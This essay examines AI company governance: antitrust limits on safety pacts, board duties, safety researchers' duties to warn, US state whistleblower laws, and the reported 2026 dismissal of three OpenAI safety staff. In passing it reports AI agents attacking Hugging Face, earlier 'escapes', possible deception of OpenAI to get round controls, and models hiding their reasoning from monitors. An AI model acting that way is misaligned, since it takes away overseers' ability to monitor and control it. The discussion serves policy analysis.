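The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements don't amount to one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the American Supreme Court held that competitors who merely behave alike haven't necessarily conspired, since each may have its own reasons. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not be a defence. In a 1978 case, an engineers' society defended its rule against discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, saying that competing on price would lead to dangerous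 buildings. The Court rejected this defence, holding that a profession can't avoid competition law by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Competition law is a good example of a rule that binds people whatever their purposes, even if this may look perverse to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone. If companies could suspend it whenever they believed an agreement would benefit humanity, they would be judges in their own case, and cartels have often claimed to serve the public. It is better to ask somebody with authority over all the companies. Amodei did this when he asked the American government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, though Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

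OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival raises the same problem. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to agreements between the two projects. An agreement in which one leading developer stops competing with another is close to the main thing competition law exists to prevent. OpenAI might need official permission to keep the promise, and if it takes the promise seriously, it should find out how to get that permission well before the trigger is met.

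Competition law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone. Amodei promised in a message on the day of the flotation to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Yet thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means that it will hold back a model it believes to be dangerous, but won't slow its general progress unless others do. Investors and the public may still have understood the promise differently.

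### Whether wide discretion is still a duty

The clearest duty these boards have is to prevent a catastrophe. A board that knew a release would probably kill large numbers of people could not justify it by appealing to reasonable disagreement, and boards must find out whether a release would probably do so. This duty rules out much ordinary corporate behaviour, such as leaving monitors switched off during dangerous tests or failing to tell the safety committee about earlier escapes.

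The boards have much more discretion over who receives the benefits. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that it would give away at least $1 billion over the following year, to causes including health research and easing AI's effects on jobs and mental health. Its stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that it is spending less than 1 per cent of its wealth, when an American private foundation would have to spend about 5 per cent. The Foundation can reply that its wealth is mostly shares, which may be worth more later, and that money given away quickly is easily wasted. Reasonable trustees could disagree about how quickly to spend the money, and about whether to spend it on vaccines or retraining.

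A sceptic may conclude that a duty this loose lets directors do almost whatever they like. If they decide what counts as a benefit, who gets it and when, they can describe almost any decision as service to humanity.

Immanuel Kant called duties of this kind imperfect. The duty to help others, for example, leaves people free to choose whom to help and how much. A rich man may support an orphanage instead of an opera house, but if he never helps anyone in his life, he has failed in his duty, even though he didn't breach it on any particular day. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to make any particular grant, but it would breach its duty if it held $200 billion indefinitely or spent the money on advertising for the company. Not For Private Gain has raised a mild version of the worry about advertising, because the Foundation is a founding partner of a programme to help American workers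 adapt to AI, while Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to be paying for their part from their business funds.

Someone who owes a duty can therefore have discretion over how to fulfil it, but only if somebody else can tell when they have stopped trying. This was Sir William Grant's reason for refusing to let the Bishop of Durham spend a fortune on whatever he thought benevolent. The Foundation passes Grant's test because two attorneys general can demand explanations from it, although they haven't yet had to show how far they will go. Anthropic comes closer to failing it. The trustees can replace a majority of the board, but the founders can apparently overrule the trustees with the employees' help. Nobody outside the company can make any of them explain how they have shared AI's benefits. They may use this freedom well, but for now the part of Anthropic's purpose about sharing benefits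 is closer to a sincere intention than to a duty.

Decisions about pace fall between these cases. Everyone has an interest in survival, but that doesn't settle whether a company may accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster. A board has to choose a figure, even if it never writes it down. It can at least publish the figure and its reasons, let outsiders check the estimate, and accept a stricter limit from a government with authority to set one. A board that keeps the figure to itself asks people to bear a risk without telling them how large it thinks the risk is.

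## What AI safety teams owe, and to whom

If a board keeps its estimate of a danger to itself, few people can challenge it except the company's safety team, the staff who find, measure and reduce the dangers of its models. Many of them joined because they believed in the company's mission, but that alone doesn't make the company's duty to humanity theirs. Similarly, when a company owes money to a bank, its receptionist doesn't personally owe that debt.

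On Collins's view, though, each member of an organisation has a duty to use her role to help it do what it ought to do. An accountant does this by keeping honest books, and a safety researcher by testing models properly and reporting what she finds. The researcher owes this duty to her employer because she accepted the job, so her employer can change what it requires. If the company tells her to stop testing whether models can help with bioweapons and to make the chatbot more polite instead, her job no longer requires her to look for that danger.

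Two other duties don't depend on a job description. Members of some professions have duties to the public whoever employs them. And anyone who learns of a serious danger should warn the people it threatens, or somebody who can protect them, unless doing so would require an unreasonable sacrifice. A night cleaner who smells gas in a block of flats has to tell someone, even though gas isn't her job. A safety researcher will have this duty more often than most people because she knows more. She owes it to the people in danger, even if they don't share her politics or know that she exists.

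### What engineering codes require

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They must also serve their employers faithfully and keep their employers' secrets, but safety comes first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify her employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate".

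The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for people who work in computing, revised its code in 2018. Members must treat the public good as the central concern of their work and report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, though the ACM adds that careless reporting can do harm.

Engineers don't share a purpose with the public, or even with their clients. A structural engineer may design a casino for a man she despises, and gamblers and campaigners who want to ban gambling will both walk under its roof, but they all need the roof to stay up. "Welfare" could in principle cover the harm that gambling does, but licensing boards discipline engineers for unsafe, dishonest or incompetent work, not for building casinos. This narrow scope is largely why the duty binds people who disagree.

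Engineers also have common standards. A building code specifies the load a floor must carry, so two engineers can check the same calculation even if they agree about nothing else. Engineers can also lose their licences. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible. Licensing gives an honest engineer some leverage too. Drawings for a public building usually need a licensed engineer's seal, so a developer who fires an engineer for refusing to seal them has to find another willing to risk the same penalty.

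Preventing mass death is a narrow enough object for AI safety teams, but they also work on matters such as political bias, where people disagree about what counts as harm. They also have no equivalent of a building code. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but each developer writes its own. Not For Private Gain compared the framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with this law with its older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outside testers. The newer one says only that the company "may" seek outside input, and it omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability.

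AI researchers don't need a licence. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody has to join it to work on AI. The American body that writes engineering licence exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. If a safety researcher refuses to approve a model, her company can ask a colleague, who wouldn't lose a licence for approving it.

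Engineers get only limited protection. Many who work for American manufacturers don't need a licence. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, a new railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had taken their doubts about its automatic train controls to a member of its board. That October a fault in the controls sent a train off the end of the line at Fremont. The engineers sued, and the main professional society for electrical engineers argued in their support that an engineer's contract includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled before a court ruled on the argument.

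Even without a licence, a safety researcher probably has a weaker duty of the same kind. AI developers tell governments and customers that their safety teams test their models, and people rely on this. Someone who joins the team knows her work helps reassure them, so she shouldn't let the company cite her tests as proof of safety if she believes they were inadequate.

### A release that a researcher thinks is unsafe

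Suppose Ines works on an AI company's safety team, testing whether a new model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. The board has read the safety reports, estimated a 1 in 5,000 chance that releasing the model will lead to mass death, and lawfully approved the release. The public consists of the three groups who would accept risks of up to 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 respectively.

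Ines might call the release unsafe for either of two reasons. She may think the board's figure is wrong and the risk is really about 1 in 50. No group would accept that risk, so if she is right, the release is against everyone's interest in staying alive. Or she may accept the board's figure but think nobody should run a 1 in 5,000 risk for a better chatbot. Groups 1 and 2 would disagree with her. She may still be right, but she can't say she is only defending what everyone wants.

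| What Ines could do | If she thinks the chance is 1 in 50 | If she accepts 1 in 5,000 but thinks it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside the company | She must | She may |
| Refuse to take part | She may | She may |
| Tell a regulator | She should, if the board has no good answer | Only if the board hid the figure or broke a rule |
| Tell the public her opinion | She may | She may |
| Publish confidential evidence | Only as a last resort | No, unless the board misled the public about the risk |
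| Secretly sabotage the model | No | No |

Objecting internally is the easiest step to justify, because the board still makes the decision and either side can correct the other. Ines may not have seen the results of other tests, for example. But her objection has to reach the people who decide. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' advice. Ines should therefore put her objection in writing and ask for it to go to the board.

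She can also refuse to run the final tests or sign the safety report. This needs less justification than going outside the company, since people may generally decline to help with something they think is wrong, even if most others approve of it. For example, a pacifist may turn down a job at a missile factory. But Ines should refuse openly, because pretending to cooperate and rigging a test so the model fails would take the decision away from the board.

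Refusing may not be enough, because the board relied partly on work Ines has already done. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that employees have to speak out mainly because their own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. If the company is using Ines's results to justify a figure that those results don't support, she has to correct the figure, whatever she does about future tests.

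In *Business Ethics* (1982), the philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee may take a concern outside her company if its product threatens serious harm to the public, she has told her superior, and she has tried the other internal channels. She is obliged to do so if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will prevent the harm. Ines can document that the company skipped a test, or that the report left out useful answers the model gave, but she can't document a probability of 1 in 50 the way an engineer can document a cracked beam. If the release is on Friday, she may not have time to try every internal channel first.

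A regulator is usually a better place to go than a newspaper. It can hear the company's side, keep dangerous details secret and employ people who know how to check the tests. Its authority comes from a legislature, so Ines is asking officials to check the board's judgement rather than replacing it with her own. If she accepts the board's figure, however, she has no hidden danger to report, though she can urge the legislature to set a stricter limit, as any citizen can. She would have something to report if the board had told the public that the chance was 1 in a million, because all three groups have an interest in knowing the risk they bear.

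Ines can tell the public what she thinks without giving away secrets. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned publicly that some people who build AI see a real chance that it will cause human extinction. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that, after he resigned, Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, so Coxon's warning probably wasn't the only cause, but his case suggests that an employee can influence the debate without publishing internal documents.

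Publishing confidential evidence is harder to justify. Test results that prove a model can help to make a virus may also help someone to make it, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Ines would need strong evidence of a danger that no group would accept, and good reason to think that officials couldn't or wouldn't act in time. Even then, she should leave out anything an attacker could use. If she accepts the board's figure and publishes its secrets just to win people over to Group 3's view of risk, she is breaking a confidence for a political argument she could have made openly.

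### From an open letter to state laws

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI threatened to cancel shares departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

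The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. The complaint about evidence was fair, though people who say they aren't free to speak can hardly supply much. That summer, anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

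California has since granted part of what the signatories wanted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI developer may not silence or punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

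Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Ines's virus is the kind of danger the act covers. But the act doesn't specify how likely a "material" risk has to be, so a court might have to decide whether 1 in 5,000 is enough.

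Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director a report accuses. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

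The act doesn't include newspapers or the general public among the people she may tell, so California did less than the 2024 signatories had asked for. Sending people to officials first is reasonable, but this act gives officials few ways to respond to a warning about a lawful release. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework, and can pass a report on to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. The act doesn't give the Attorney General power to stop a release. If Ines's company has followed its framework, the people she is allowed to tell may not be able to do much in time.

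The act also excludes risks from lawful federal activities, so it gives less protection to a researcher worried about how the Pentagon will use a model. Employees outside the safety team have to rely on older California law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

Under the act, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the act lists involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. This definition will leave out many near misses, from which safety staff learn a great deal.

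New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts. The lack of whistleblower protections may matter less than it seems, because New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. That law also covers employees outside safety teams and dangers short of catastrophe.

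Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. A law signed in July 2026 requires an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits make the public less dependent on someone like Ines risking her job, if the auditors have access to the same information she does.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

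The dispute behind the dismissals is partly about whether people can read a model's reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets staff look for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. On 1 September, the technology site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

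OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings a week later.

OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found more than the researchers admitted, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct,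 but didn't give specifics. It has also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to *The Information*. They say they stayed within the scope of their jobs while OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt only a proposal containing no company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised the conversation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

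Korbak says a manager told him, without giving details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes.

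Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it found, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Disappearing messages are common among people who worry about security, but they make it hard for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing secret. OpenAI has a good reason to protect its designs, since a rival could copy a model that is more powerful and harder to monitor. Still, if its policies were as clear as it says, it could have privately told each researcher in writing which one they had broken. Anthropic's agreement with METR seems a better approach. Under it, staff are told to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model design, so they can follow the rule even if they disagree with it.

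California's act might not protect what Korbak told METR. Talking to METR was his job, but METR is neither an official nor his superior. The act might protect his warnings inside the company if he had reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger. If he sued and showed that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to explain what else he had done to justify dismissing him.

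On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. More seriously, the same letter cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If this account is accurate, two employees gave a correct warning to people who could have acted on it, and it made no difference. This is stronger evidence than the dismissals are that internal objections aren't enough.

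On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The agreements cover short pilots in which the assessors will not have access to the company's internal chat or check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

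Under Apollo's terms, an OpenAI employee who tells Apollo about a danger can't be sure that anyone else outside OpenAI will hear of it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

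### Whether warning is a way of deciding

A critic could say that safety researchers who go to regulators or newspapers are trying to govern everyone else without any authority to do so. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were not elected, and safety researchers are a small group, many of whom chose this work because they already worried about AI. Wang has said her overriding concern is that AI development is moving too fast, which is a view about policy as well as a technical finding.

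This would be a good objection if they were claiming the right to decide, but a person who gives a warning leaves the decision to somebody else. An airline passenger who smells smoke doesn't need to be elected to call the crew, and the captain still decides whether to land. A warning also doesn't have to favour one side of a divided public. Group 1 wants the model released more than anyone, but it wouldn't accept a 1 in 50 chance of mass death, so it also needs to know if the risk is that high.

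In practice, warning and deciding can overlap. Safety researchers choose which tests to run and what score counts as dangerous, and setting that threshold involves a judgement about acceptable risk. They can reduce the overlap by reporting the result separately from the threshold, so that a board or a regulator can apply a different one. A researcher who reports a risk as 1 in 50 when she believes it is 1 in 500, because she wants to stop the release, is trying to make the decision herself by deceiving the people who are supposed to make it.

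If enough employees refuse together, they can also decide what their company does. One researcher who declines to work on a model doesn't stop its release, but a whole team might. When more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, they in effect decided who would run the company. Each was free to resign, and members of a safety team would be equally free to walk out over a dangerous release. But people who use that power should say what they want and what evidence would change their minds, because they are then helping to make the decision as well as warning about it.

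The critic's complaint also applies to the board. The public didn't elect the directors who approved Ines's model, and two of the three groups might never have chosen them. If neither Ines nor the board has the authority to decide what risk everyone should bear, that is a reason to take the question to a legislature or a regulator. But those bodies can't judge the release properly if the only people who have seen the test results are afraid to talk to them.
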